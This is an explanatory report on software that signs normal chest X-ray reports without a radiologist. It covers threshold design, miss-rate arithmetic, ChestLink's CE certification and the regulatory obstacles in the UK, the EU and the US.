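# Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays and the findings it misses

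## How software reports a chest X-ray as normal

In autonomous reporting, software analyses a chest X-ray and issues the final "normal" report itself if it computes a very low likelihood of any abnormality. No radiologist (a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images) reads the X-ray before another doctor acts on that report. All other X-rays still go to a radiologist.

The software converts a chest X-ray into a number and compares that number with a cut-off to determine whether to report the X-ray as normal.

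### What a normal report leads to

A radiographer takes a chest X-ray by sending a short pulse of radiation through the patient onto a detector. Air-filled lung lets most of the radiation through and appears dark, while bone, fluid and solid tissue absorb more and appear pale. The image is flat, so the ribs, heart, lungs and blood vessels overlap, and a rib or the heart can hide a small tumour. The radiologist looks for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, fractures and masses, among other findings.

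Provisional monthly counts in NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026) add up to about 8.0 million chest X-rays in England between April 2025 and March 2026. General practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) requested about 1.9 million of these. The rest include X-rays of emergency patients and hospital inpatients. The median time from X-ray to report was two days.

A GP who requests a chest X-ray usually wants to rule something out. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Imaging for urgent GP referrals* lists the unexplained symptoms that should prompt an urgent X-ray in a patient over 40, including cough, shortness of breath, chest pain and weight loss, because any of them may be a sign of lung cancer. Cancer Research UK's *Lung Cancer Insights for GPs* describes the case of Denise, a 72-year-old who has never smoked, has had a dry cough for at least a month and has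 lost some weight. Her X-ray is normal, and she is told to return if her symptoms have not gone after four to six weeks. After a normal report, doctors commonly order no further tests for the time being.

For most patients this is the right outcome. *Interpreting negative test results when assessing cancer risk in general practice* puts the chance that a patient with a negative chest X-ray is free of lung cancer above 99%, and attributes this to the rarity of the disease among people who visit a GP. Doctors would have to investigate about 330 patients with negative X-rays to find one more cancer. But X-rays perform much worse among people who have the disease. *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy*, a meta-analysis of patients with symptoms in primary care, reports a sensitivity of 81%, so the X-ray misses about one cancer in five.

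Such a failure mostly delays diagnosis. In *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes*, Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues (2021) traced 2,129 lung cancer patients in Leeds whose GP had requested a chest X-ray in the year before diagnosis. The first X-ray was negative in 376 of them (17.7%), of whom 146 had an entirely normal report and 230 had a report that mentioned an abnormality but advised no follow-up. Patients with a negative X-ray waited a median of 204 days for their diagnosis, against 43 days for the others. The researchers found no sign of worse stage or shorter survival in the negative group overall, but they warn that confounding may hide a difference. Among patients diagnosed more than six weeks after the X-ray, late-stage disease was more common in the negative group (64.3% against 54.8%). Radiology staff reported these X-rays between 2007 and 2015, so normal reports were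 already fallible long before software could sign them, though some of the tumours may not have been visible to any reader.

### One film through the system

For example, a 55-year-old man with a cough stands with his chest against the detector and the X-ray tube behind him, so the beam passes from back to front. Radiologists call this view posteroanterior, or PA. The image goes to the hospital's digital archive, and a copy goes to the software.

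The first step is an eligibility check. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first product with European certification for autonomous reporting. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues explain in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-rays with No Significant Findings* (2022) that it can issue a normal report only for a patient aged 18 or over who stood upright for a PA film. They ran the software on films of primary care patients in Oulu, Finland, and also excluded pregnant women and any film that was rotated, of poor quality or cut off at the edge of the lungs. The upright rule excludes many of the sickest patients, though few of their films would be normal anyway. If a patient is too ill to stand, a radiographer takes the film at the bedside, usually from front to back (anteroposterior, or AP), which makes the heart look larger.

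After the man's film passes, the software computes an abnormality score from it. The software has less information than a radiologist would. A flowchart in *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release about a Danish study, shows that the input was a PA view and a side view, with no earlier films. The version of ChestLink in the Oulu study used only the frontal view, because Oxipit had not yet enabled analysis of the side view. A radiologist can compare the film with last year's and read on the request form why the GP wanted it. The image does not include the patient's smoking history or symptoms, but these can matter even when the film is normal. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight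 loss may still need a CT scan (a cross-sectional X-ray examination) after a normal film.

The software then compares the score with the confidence threshold. If the score is low enough, the software classes the film as a high-confidence normal and sends a signed report to the doctor who requested the examination. Otherwise the film joins the radiologist's worklist. Oxipit expects radiologists to find nothing wrong in most of the films that its software does not report, but in Oulu only 2,952 (37%) of the 7,878 films that ChestLink left to the radiologist had no significant finding.

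Signing an abnormal film as normal is a much worse mistake than leaving a normal film unsigned. The abnormality may go unnoticed for months, whereas a radiologist can read the unsigned normal film in a minute or so and the patient loses only time. Developers therefore set the threshold so that the software signs few abnormal films, even though it leaves many normal ones unsigned. One safeguard remains after the software signs, at least in the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, where the doctor who receives the report can ask a radiologist to look at the film.

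A hospital would normally introduce the software in stages. In the sequence Oxipit describes, the software first runs on the hospital's past films to estimate how much of the work it could take over. It then writes preliminary reports on live films, which staff check, before it starts signing reports on its own. Most published research covers the first stage, so its "signed reports" are ones the software would have issued on films a radiologist had already read.

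### Two ways to build the score

The score comes from a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts these values until the network's output matches the labels that people or other programs gave to example images. Developers can train the network to answer one question or many.

Wong, Moradi and colleagues at IBM (2019), in *Identifying disease-free chest X-ray images with deep transfer learning*, trained a network to judge only whether a film was normal or abnormal. They argued that telling many diseases apart was still very difficult, and that a program able to screen out even a small proportion of truly normal films would already be very useful. They could not rely on the labels in the public collection they used, because "No Finding" meant only that a film showed none of the diseases on a particular list. Radiologists therefore re-examined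 the films and classed 1,300 as normal and 1,917 as abnormal. All were AP films, a view for which ChestLink does not sign reports. The network received each image at 128 by 128 pixels, a small fraction of the original detail, and returned a probability that the film was normal.

The team then looked for a threshold on that probability that no diseased film would pass. They repeated this five times, training on about four-fifths of the patients and testing on the rest. In every round, no diseased film scored above the threshold, and the network classed 46% to 56% of the normal films as normal, 50% on average. The absence of missed diseased films is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team wanted to show the best possible performance and tuned each threshold to the same measure they reported. Four of the thresholds were 0.98 or 0.99 and the fifth was 0.81, which shows that a score has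 no fixed meaning outside the trained network that produced it. A film with a probability of 0.9 would have been classed as normal in one round and sent to the radiologist in the other four, although the network design and the source of the films were the same.

A year later, the group trained a larger network on 112,828 frontal films from American collections and tested it on films from India (Wong, Moradi and colleagues, 2020, *A Robust Network Architecture to Detect Normal Chest X-ray Radiographs*). A training film counted as normal if the image was good enough to interpret, no tube or line was out of place, and the written report mentioned none of a long list of abnormalities of the lungs, pleura (the lining around the lungs), heart, vessels, bones and soft tissue. Even scoliosis, a tortuous aorta or wear in the shoulder joint disqualified a film. The test films came from Deccan Hospital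 in Hyderabad, where staff had labelled 1,749 films in routine practice. Two radiologists in the United States read the same films, and both agreed with the hospital's label on 1,271 of them, 701 normal and 570 abnormal. Of these, the network could remove 33% of the normal films without removing any that showed disease.

Here, too, the team chose the operating point after the test, from the curve for the test films. They also excluded the 478 films on which one reader had dissented, which they concede were probably more difficult. The area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a score separates two groups (1.0 is perfect, 0.5 no better than chance), was 0.96 on the agreed films and 0.92 when the disputed ones were included. Even without these problems, zero misses among 570 abnormal films would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.5%, by the rule of thumb that divides three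 by the number of cases.

An obvious way to set the threshold is to place it just beyond the diseased film that scored closest to normal, and this method is now used outside chest imaging too. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) sets its cut-off at the lowest score of any breast cancer in the test data. This would spare radiologists 43.8% of the examinations, but the paper notes that nobody has yet validated the result clinically. *TRUST* (2026), also about breast screening, adds an upper confidence bound on the share of dismissed examinations that contain cancer. Reporting this bound is more honest than reporting only that no cancers were missed, because the bound rises when the sample is small.

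The other design starts from a list. Many commercial products give a separate score to each of a set of findings, because their makers built them to point out disease, and a film-level score is easy to derive from those. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, did so with Lunit INSIGHT CXR3 (version 3.1.4.4), which rates ten abnormalities from 0 to 100. They defined

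normality = 100 − the highest of the ten abnormality scores.

Suppose the software gives a film 12 for a nodule, 5 for fluid and less than 5 for everything else. Its normality score is 100 minus the highest of these, or 88. If the threshold is 85, the software reports the film as normal, and if it is 90, a radiologist reads it. The other nine scores don't affect the result, so a film with one faint suspicion can get the same normality score as a film with six.

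Taking the highest score makes sense only if the scores are on a common scale, since 12 for a nodule and 12 for a collapsed lung may not represent the same risk. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), the vendor of the tool in a second Danish study dealt with this by normalising 85 separate predictions and using the highest as the film's score.

A single classifier gives one number without a reason, so when it does not report a film as normal, the radiologist has no indication of where to look. Scoring a list of diseases provides a reason, but every score may be low if the patient's disease is not on the list. Wong and colleagues at IBM raised this problem in 2020, writing that models with a narrow list of diseases could not work as effective filters. A classifier trained to detect "anything abnormal" is in principle less restricted, but it still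 depends on what its training films contained.

A film is also not a high-confidence normal just because a detection tool reports no finding on it. Miró Catalina, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, tested ChestEye, a different Oxipit product that detects 75 findings, on 278 primary care films from Catalonia. ChestEye reported no abnormality on 73% of them, and the radiologist reported none on 52%. Developers usually set a detection tool's cut-off to limit false alarms, but they need a much stricter one for signing normal reports. Lunit (2025), which made the software used in the Dutch study, now advertises that the successor to that software, CXR4, flags high-confidence normal films.

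### Counting the misses

In an invented example, a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 600 are normal and 400 abnormal according to the reference standard. This standard is the judgement researchers use to mark the software right or wrong. The software reports 150 X-rays as normal, but 2 of them are abnormal and count as missed findings, while the other 148 are normal. The remaining 850 X-rays go to a radiologist.

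| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 398 abnormal films left unsigned ÷ 400 abnormal films | 99.5% |
| Specificity | 148 normal films signed ÷ 600 normal films | 24.7% |
| Automation share | 150 films signed ÷ 1,000 films | 15% |
| False omission rate | 2 abnormal films signed ÷ 150 films signed | 1.3% |
| Misses per film examined | 2 abnormal films signed ÷ 1,000 films | 0.2% |

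The same two misses can be expressed as 0.5%, 1.3% or 0.2%, depending on the group of films they are divided by. They make up 0.5% of the abnormal films, which is 100% minus the sensitivity. They make up 1.3% of the films the software reported as normal, and this is the most relevant figure for a patient with such a report because it is the chance that the report is wrong. They make up 0.2% of all films, or 200 per 100,000, which is the figure a hospital manager needs to estimate the number of errors in a year.

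Published comparisons sometimes mix rates that have different denominators. In Oulu there were 9 misses among the 1,701 films that ChestLink would have signed, a false omission rate of 0.5%. Keski-Filppula and colleagues compare their results with those of Dyer and colleagues, in *Diagnosis of normal chest radiographs using an autonomous deep-learning algorithm* (2021), and cite an "error rate" of 0.33% for that study. The 0.33% makes sense only as a share of all films examined, and on that basis the Oulu figure is 0.09%. Dyer's software classed 15% of all films as normal and was right about 97.7% of those, so its false omission rate was 2.3%, more than four times the Oulu rate. Comparing the 0.33% with Oulu's 0.5% would therefore wrongly suggest that Dyer's software was safer. *TRUST* contains a similar warning for mammography, that rates of dismissal should not be compared with false-negative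 rates for a whole screening population.

The false omission rate depends on the proportion of films that are abnormal. If the invented software keeps the same sensitivity and specificity but receives 1,000 films of which only 100 are abnormal, it will sign about 222 normal films and miss an average of 0.5 abnormal ones. The false omission rate falls from 1.3% to 0.2%, although the software has not improved. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) used the negative predictive value, which is 100% minus the false omission rate, as their main measure in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, which evaluated the product qXR on 522 films from an English hospital trust. In that sample 87.7% of the films were normal, so a program that signed every film as normal without analysing it would have had a negative predictive value of 87.7%.

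Studies also differ in how they use the term "sensitivity" and how they calculate the automation share. Some researchers treat "normal" as the finding to detect, which swaps the first two rows of the table. When Schalekamp and colleagues report a sensitivity of 53% for normal films, they mean what the table calls specificity, and the IBM papers call this measure recall. The automation share depends on which films a researcher counts. The Dutch team's software classed 314 films as normal at its stricter setting. That is 18.8% of the 1,670 films they analysed, but 15.1% of the 2,080 they reach by adding back the bedside films, children's films and incomplete films that the software could never have signed off. The second figure is closer to the share a department would see in practice.

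Estimates based on small numbers are also uncertain. Two wrong reports among 150 give a false omission rate of 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 4.7%. One more miss would raise the estimate to 2%.

### Borderline and confident misses

The two missed films count equally as errors, but one may be harder to prevent than the other. Suppose abnormality scores run from 0 to 100, the software signs every film below 10, and the two abnormal films scored 9 and 1. The film that scored 9 is a borderline miss. If the hospital lowers the cut-off to 5, that film goes to a radiologist, but so do some normal films that the software would have signed. The film that scored 1 is a confident miss, meaning that the software scored it as clearly normal. A cut-off low enough to catch it would leave the software signing almost no films.

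Schalekamp and colleagues tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR3 on 1,670 chest X-rays. At the default setting, the software classed 753 films as normal, but 28 of these showed an urgent finding such as a mass or pneumonia. With a stricter threshold, it classed 314 as normal, including 4 of those 28. One of the four showed a mass at the root of the left lung, which a CT scan confirmed. The stricter threshold also reduced the number of normal films it correctly classed as normal from 442 to 254.

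The Danish threshold study tested the software at sensitivities of 98.0%, 99.0% and 99.9%. One image in RSNA's release shows a tumour in a 67-year-old woman that resembled a harmless thickening of the pleura. The software missed it at 98.0% but caught it at the two higher settings. Another image shows a fresh, only slightly visible rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman. The software missed it at all three settings, as had the original radiology report.

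A film that is still missed after the threshold is tightened once may score only just inside the new cut-off, so the miss is not necessarily a confident one. Researchers need the film's score, or at least results at several thresholds, to tell whether the miss was confident. A study that reports a single operating point gives the number of misses but not how many a more cautious setting would have prevented.

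## ChestLink's certification and where software may sign a report

In March 2022, Oxipit announced that ChestLink had obtained a CE mark for reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. A CE mark allows a manufacturer to sell a medical device in the European Union. Other laws, chiefly those on medical radiation, determine whether a hospital may let the software sign reports. These laws have been the larger obstacle, and more than four years later it is still unclear whether any hospital issues ChestLink's reports without a radiologist's signature.

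### The certificate and the company's claims

Oxipit's founders met at a hackathon, where they built the first prototype of ChestEye in 24 hours, according to Oxipit's *How a small team in Vilnius beat Silicon Valley*. Sectra's *Oxipit* dates the company to 2017 and ChestEye's CE mark to 2019. The company trained ChestLink on more than 500,000 images and limited it to reporting normal X-rays.

Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives two reasons for this limit. Radiologists often disagree about faint findings, and they know the patient's history while the software has only the image. Oxipit therefore restricted ChestLink to films it argued any radiologist would call normal. This restriction deals with the disagreements better than with the missing history.

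Before certification, ChestLink ran for more than a year at several pilot sites, where it processed more than 500,000 films and wrote preliminary reports that staff checked. In Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, Gediminas Peksys, the chief executive at the time, said that a sensitivity of 99% had "translated to zero clinically relevant errors" at these sites.

The two halves of that claim are hard to reconcile unless "clinically relevant" excludes many findings. Oxipit estimated that up to 80% of primary care films may be normal. If 20% of the 500,000 pilot films were abnormal, a sensitivity of 99% would mean that the software missed about 1,000 of the 100,000 abnormal films. Either someone judged all of these misses unimportant or nobody found the important ones. The announcement does not explain who made the judgement or by what criteria.

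Oxipit also claimed that ChestLink could automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, depending on the institution (Fischer, 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*). By September 2022, the company had raised its claimed sensitivity to 99.9%. Oxipit's *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks* (2022) gave that figure alongside an automation rate of 26% of all chest X-rays at a Lithuanian clinic that takes 110,000 a year, or about 28,600 signed reports annually.

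A rise from 99% to 99.9% cuts expected missed findings to a tenth. Oxipit reports the same 99.9% from a validation on about 20,000 films at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, where the software could have signed 15–20% of them. About half of Leiden's chest films are normal. If the validation films had the same mix, 99.9% would mean about ten missed findings, which the company does not describe in its account.

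In 2025 Oxipit's next chief executive, Peter Corscadden, wrote that the software removed normal films with "99.9% specificity". He presumably meant sensitivity, because software with that specificity would sign almost every normal film, which does not fit the company's other figures.

### What Class IIb means

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, which the digital health consultancy Hardian Health published soon after Oxipit's announcement, explains how the MDR's Rule 11 classifies software. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

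ChestLink is in Class IIb, although a missed lung cancer can be fatal. Hardian Health, a consultancy, had not seen Oxipit's technical file but presumed that the company had presented serious deterioration as the worst likely result of a missed abnormality. It found this reasonable, arguing that a finding can't be called critical if the film can wait three months in a backlog, and that an emergency patient with a suspected critical condition should have a CT scan anyway.

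The backlog argument has a weakness, because a film in a backlog eventually reaches a radiologist, whereas one signed by the software may never do so. For a tumour, the harm comes from months of delay, and a wrong normal report can lengthen that delay. Hardian Health's one reservation was that Oxipit had not stated publicly whether ChestLink was for outpatients, emergency patients or both. The consultancy considered Class IIb beyond doubt only for outpatients.

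Whether software may report autonomously depends on its intended use, the manufacturer's formal statement of what the device is for. Class IIb certification alone does not permit it, and Hardian Health knew of at least three other chest X-ray products in that class whose makers claimed no autonomy. According to Beudamed, a website that reproduces entries from the EU's device database, EUDAMED, ChestLink's intended use is to evaluate a chest X-ray "without the involvement of a radiologist" and generate a report if it is confident that there are no actionable findings. Beudamed also lists Oxipit's older product, ChestEye, in Class IIb, but its intended use requires a trained radiologist to approve the final report.

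The intended use is also narrower than the publicity in one respect. Oxipit's announcement refers to films with "no abnormalities", while the intended use refers to films with no "actionable radiological findings". An old, healed rib fracture is an abnormality but rarely needs action, so ChestLink could sign a film that shows one and stay within its intended use. A hospital that had read only the announcement might count that report as an error.

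The manufacturer of a Class IIb device needs certification from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. For ChestLink this was TÜV Rheinland, which Hardian Health calls notoriously strict. The assessors reviewed Oxipit's documents on benefits and risks, its clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's case that the device performs safely and as intended) and its measures to reduce risk. Certification also requires Oxipit to update the clinical evaluation every year with data from actual use and to undergo repeat audits.

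Very little of this material is public. The MDR did not require Oxipit to publish its performance data, and neither the technical file nor the full instructions for use were available when Hardian Health wrote. Beudamed's copy of the ChestLink entry lists 32 countries but no certificate or notified body.

### What outsiders could check in 2022

When Oxipit announced the certification, it mistakenly published the certificate for its quality management system, which covers how a company works, instead of ChestLink's declaration of conformity. Hardian Health later saw the declaration and confirmed that it was correct. So in spring 2022 an outsider could establish ChestLink's class, its intended use and the body that had assessed it.

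Neither Oxipit nor anyone else had published a peer-reviewed study of ChestLink. Hardian Health listed what a radiologist would want to know to judge its accuracy: how the company had established that a film was normal, how large the training set was, which patients were in the validation, and how wide the confidence intervals were. Fischer asked Oxipit for comment and received no reply. His article states that ChestLink takes the patient's age and clinical context into account, but Oxipit itself says the software considers only the image.

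Hardian Health misread the one published figure, a sensitivity of 99%. It took this to mean that the "true negative rate" for normal films was close to 99 in 100, and inferred that the software should harm fewer than one patient in 100. Sensitivity supports neither conclusion, because it is the share of abnormal films that the software flags, not a share of the reports it signs.

The first public study was the Oulu one, which Oxipit (2022) announced as a preprint, a version released before peer review, on 18 July, nearly four months after the certificate. It found a sensitivity of 99.8%. A Danish study of 1,529 patients followed in March 2023 (AuntMinnie, *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). The Oulu result was in line with Oxipit's claims, so the assessors had not obviously been too lenient. But a hospital considering ChestLink in the spring of 2022 had to trust the assessors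 and the manufacturer.

### From past films to signed reports

A hospital could at least test the software on its own patients. Oxipit describes the three stages of its rollout on its product page.

In the retrospective analysis, which comes first, the hospital supplies X-rays and reports that may cover a couple of years. Staff estimate how much ChestLink could take over and examine possible missed findings and other mismatches case by case.

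In the second stage, the software runs in the background on live films and marks some as normal. The company compares its results with the radiologists' reports, and Oxipit's and the hospital's teams analyse the disagreements. The process described on the product page resembles a silent trial, in which radiologists do not see the software's output. In its announcement, however, Oxipit describes staff validating ChestLink's reports, which means they do see it. A radiologist who already knows that the software found nothing may be less likely to find something, so this arrangement provides weaker evidence than a silent trial.

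ChestLink signs reports only in the third stage. A dashboard lists every film ChestLink has reported and lets staff trace individual cases, and the periodic audits continue.

These stages can reveal a hospital where the software performs badly, for instance because of unusual equipment or patients. They are worse at revealing errors that people and software share. If a radiologist and ChestLink both miss a nodule, their reports match and nobody reviews the film. Oxipit's own staff also help to judge the mismatches, and the company's descriptions include no pass mark for moving from one stage to the next. In the third stage, radiologists no longer report the films that the software signs. The dashboard can show which films those are, but someone has to read them again to find the errors.

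### Whether any hospital runs it without a radiologist

Oxipit expected fully autonomous operation to begin in early 2023. The evidence that it did is ambiguous and comes almost entirely from Oxipit.

The polyclinic in Kaunas introduced ChestLink at its occupational medicine centre, which checks employees and issues health certificates to drivers and travellers. If the software finds nothing, the patient receives a clean bill of health at once, without waiting for a report. This may not have been full autonomy, because the release dates from September 2022, before Oxipit expected the first fully autonomous operation, and a patient can go home immediately even if a radiologist signs the report later in the day.

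Something like this appears to happen at Šeškinės Poliklinika, a public clinic in Vilnius that takes more than 2,700 chest X-rays a month. Oxipit states that ChestLink autonomously reports about 80% of the films from the clinic's occupational health checks, and quotes the head of radiology, Antanas Pempe, as saying that the examining doctor can proceed immediately. Oxipit also says that payment rules still require radiologists to sign all reports, and that future changes in the law "could enable full automation". Doctors there seem to act on the software's result before a radiologist has confirmed it. It is not clear whether the radiologist looks closely at the film before signing.

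The hospital in Leiden states more explicitly that Dutch medical law and the EU AI Act require a physician to validate a result before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor. It began working with Oxipit in 2018, at first on complete automated reports, but found these premature because the software could not take enough of the clinical context into account. It then turned to separating normal from abnormal films, which has not led to autonomous reporting either. Early pilots are exploring whether radiographers or physician assistants could make a preliminary check of the films ChestLink has cleared.

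Commercial announcements do not settle the question either. When the diagnostics company Unilabs chose ChestLink and ChestEye in February 2025, Oxipit (2025) said they would be used for automated triage and second reading, starting in Portugal. Later that year, Corscadden wrote that a hospital could send ChestLink's reports to a low-priority queue for review and sign them if it wished, as customers outside the UK already did (Oxipit, 2025).

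On 5 March 2026, the Swedish imaging software company Sectra agreed to buy Oxipit for cash and further payments that depend on commercial and regulatory milestones (Sectra, 2026). The purchase was complete by 15 April, and Sectra promised to develop ChestLink further (Sectra, 2026). Sectra's *Q&A* (2026) describes Oxipit's products as handling routine studies autonomously "in selected cases", but does not name a hospital where this happens. A site may run ChestLink without any radiologist review, but these sources do not confirm one.

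### The law in the United Kingdom

Eudamed lists the United Kingdom among the countries where ChestLink is on the market, but a British hospital may not use it to sign reports. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, require a clinical evaluation of every medical X-ray exposure, which means that someone must interpret the image and record what it shows and implies.

In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services, enforces the regulations. The CQC states in *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, still current in August 2026, that only a suitably qualified and trained human operator can be responsible for this evaluation, and that AI "cannot replace human decision making and should only support it". Nash and colleagues also conclude that a human operator must be the final signatory and that the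 law therefore prohibits autonomous reporting. They add that the evaluation depends on the clinical information in the request, which the software may not consider.

Corscadden accepts that IR(ME)R does not permit autonomous reporting as such, but he thinks this matters less if a radiologist can sign the automatic report and the hospital has robust quality checks. He suggests the barrier may therefore be "a misunderstanding, or a mirage". However, if the radiologist reads the film before signing, the reporting is no longer autonomous, and the hospital saves little more than the time it takes to write "normal". A radiologist who signs without reading the film accepts responsibility for an evaluation that only the software has made, which seems unlikely to satisfy the CQC's guidance.

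The UK is reconsidering its rules for medical AI, but a new device law would not necessarily remove this obstacle, because IR(ME)R is a separate set of regulations. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the device regulator, received 761 responses to a call for evidence that closed in February 2026. Most favoured substantial or complete reform, Medical Device Network reports. Nash and colleagues want the interested parties to agree on safety thresholds and then amend IR(ME)R. The professions show little enthusiasm for this. Radiologists, radiographers and medical physicists insist in a joint response to the MHRA that AI must enhance clinical expertise and not replace it (Royal College of Radiologists, *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*).

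### The law in the European Union

The same difficulty exists in the EU, where Directive 2013/59/Euratom, the counterpart to Britain's IR(ME)R, makes the clinical evaluation of an X-ray part of a practitioner's responsibility. Hardian Health reads both sets of rules as assigning this task to a trained human. If that is right, ChestLink's certificate allows Oxipit to sell a product whose main function its customers may not be allowed to use. Leiden's caution and the signatures in Vilnius are consistent with this reading, although the Leiden hospital cites other laws and the Vilnius clinic cites payment rules.

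Data protection law adds a second constraint. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Hardian Health reads this as requiring explicit consent from patients, unless national law provides otherwise, and a simple way for them to ask for human intervention. Nash and colleagues describe a right to opt out under the UK's version. A hospital would have to ask every patient for consent under the first reading, but under the second it could have a radiologist read the films of those who object.

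Under both readings, a normal report is a decision about the patient. A hospital might reply that the referring doctor makes the decision and the report only informs it. That is plausible when a GP weighs the report against a patient's symptoms, but less so in an occupational health check, where a clear film may be the last thing an applicant needs to get a certificate.

The EU AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed many of the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For AI in medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028 (MedTech Europe, *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, 2026). These devices remain subject to both the AI Act and the MDR. That may change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025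 to make the device rules the primary framework. Taylor Wessing (2026) expects lawmakers to take up the proposal in the coming revision of the MDR.

The AI Act's requirements for autonomous reporting are open to dispute. Leiden cites the Act as one reason a physician must validate each result. The German company Vara, which makes breast-screening software, agrees that the Act requires human oversight but argues that people can provide it by monitoring the system as a whole. Of the two interpretations, only Vara's would allow autonomous reporting, and it would require good monitoring. The postponement to 2028 leaves time to settle the question.

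### The position in the United States

ChestLink's CE mark is not valid in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. When Sectra announced its purchase of Oxipit, it still planned to seek approval to sell Oxipit's products in more markets.

The FDA's most recent relevant step was to grant a Breakthrough Device designation to First Read, software from Aidoc that analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, June 2026). The software is meant to reduce the time radiologists spend on interpretation and reporting. A Breakthrough designation gives a manufacturer faster and closer contact with the FDA during development and review, but it does not permit the manufacturer to sell the product. First Read also does not report autonomously,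 because its text is preliminary even when the film is normal. The designation therefore gives little indication of how the FDA would treat software that signs normal reports.

### Other certificates for autonomous reporting

ChestLink may still be the only product with a European certificate for autonomous chest X-ray reporting. In February, its maker, Oxipit (2026), called it the world's only autonomous product for reporting healthy chest X-rays. This claim is difficult to verify because a device's class does not show whether its intended use includes autonomy. Lunit's CXR4, for example, flags high-confidence normal films, but flagging a film for a radiologist requires a much weaker permission than reporting it.

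A second certificate for autonomous reporting exists in breast imaging. In September 2026, Vara announced that it had obtained a CE mark for reporting a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. Vara had previously announced a certificate, dated 15 October 2025, for software that acts as an independent second reader. The new certificate is also in Class IIb, and at least one radiologist still reads every examination that the software does not class as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

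The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that Vara's permission covers only organised screening and excludes women with symptoms. ChestLink's published intended use has no such restriction, so it could in principle cover both a healthy job applicant and a patient whose GP suspects cancer.

Vara attributes its certification to a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks the operating point at each site, changes in mammography equipment, and the rates at which screening detects cancers and recalls women for further tests. If these measures move outside set limits, the system returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately. The people who write their guidelines had nothing to assess until a certified product existed, and the company now hopes for broader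 prospective research.

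## The case for letting software sign off normal chest X-rays

A shortage of radiologists leaves some chest X-rays waiting weeks for a report. Many of these X-rays are normal, and reading them leaves radiologists less time for patients who are ill. Radiologists also miss some abnormalities. So if software can select a group of X-rays and make no more mistakes on them than a radiologist would, those patients are no worse off, and radiologists can spend the time saved on other patients.

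Supporters differ in how far they take this. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues review 11 studies and conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice but held back by laws and regulations, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. The group, most of whom work for Moscow's health department, argue that developers can adjust the software's threshold so that it misses very little, which nobody can do with a radiologist. Nash and colleagues point out that software does not tire, works through the night and often returns a result within minutes. They think it could help the UK in the short term, but only after it has proved at least as accurate as professional standards require of people who report chest X-rays. Oxipit reprints an account of a 2023 Danish study as evidence of ChestLink's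 performance.

### Shortage and delay

The UK was short of 2,313 full-time consultant radiologists in 2025, a shortfall of 32%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026. The shortfall was 29% a year earlier, and the College expects it to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. Over the past five years, demand for complex imaging has grown by an average of 5.9% a year, while the workforce that interprets it has grown by 3.9% a year. The shortfall is 43% in small acute hospitals and 30% in teaching hospitals.

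Over one million imaging studies missed the NHS's 28-day reporting target in 2024/25. Nearly half a million of these were complex scans, so plain X-rays probably made up much of the rest. In the College's survey, 79% of the doctors who lead radiology departments knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages. One described a backlog of routine reports that, once written, showed new cancers and cancers that had progressed.

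It is less clear how much of this delay affects chest X-rays. The median chest X-ray in England has a report within two days, so the long waits affect a minority. Nash and colleagues put the number of X-rays waiting more than 30 days at 330,000, but they cite the College's census for 2015 and an undated news item, so the figure may not be current.

The shortage also varies between countries. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, against an EU average of 12.7 and 15.8 in Denmark (AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*). Scarcity is therefore a stronger argument for autonomous reporting in the UK, where the law forbids it, than in Denmark, where the best-known evidence for it comes from.

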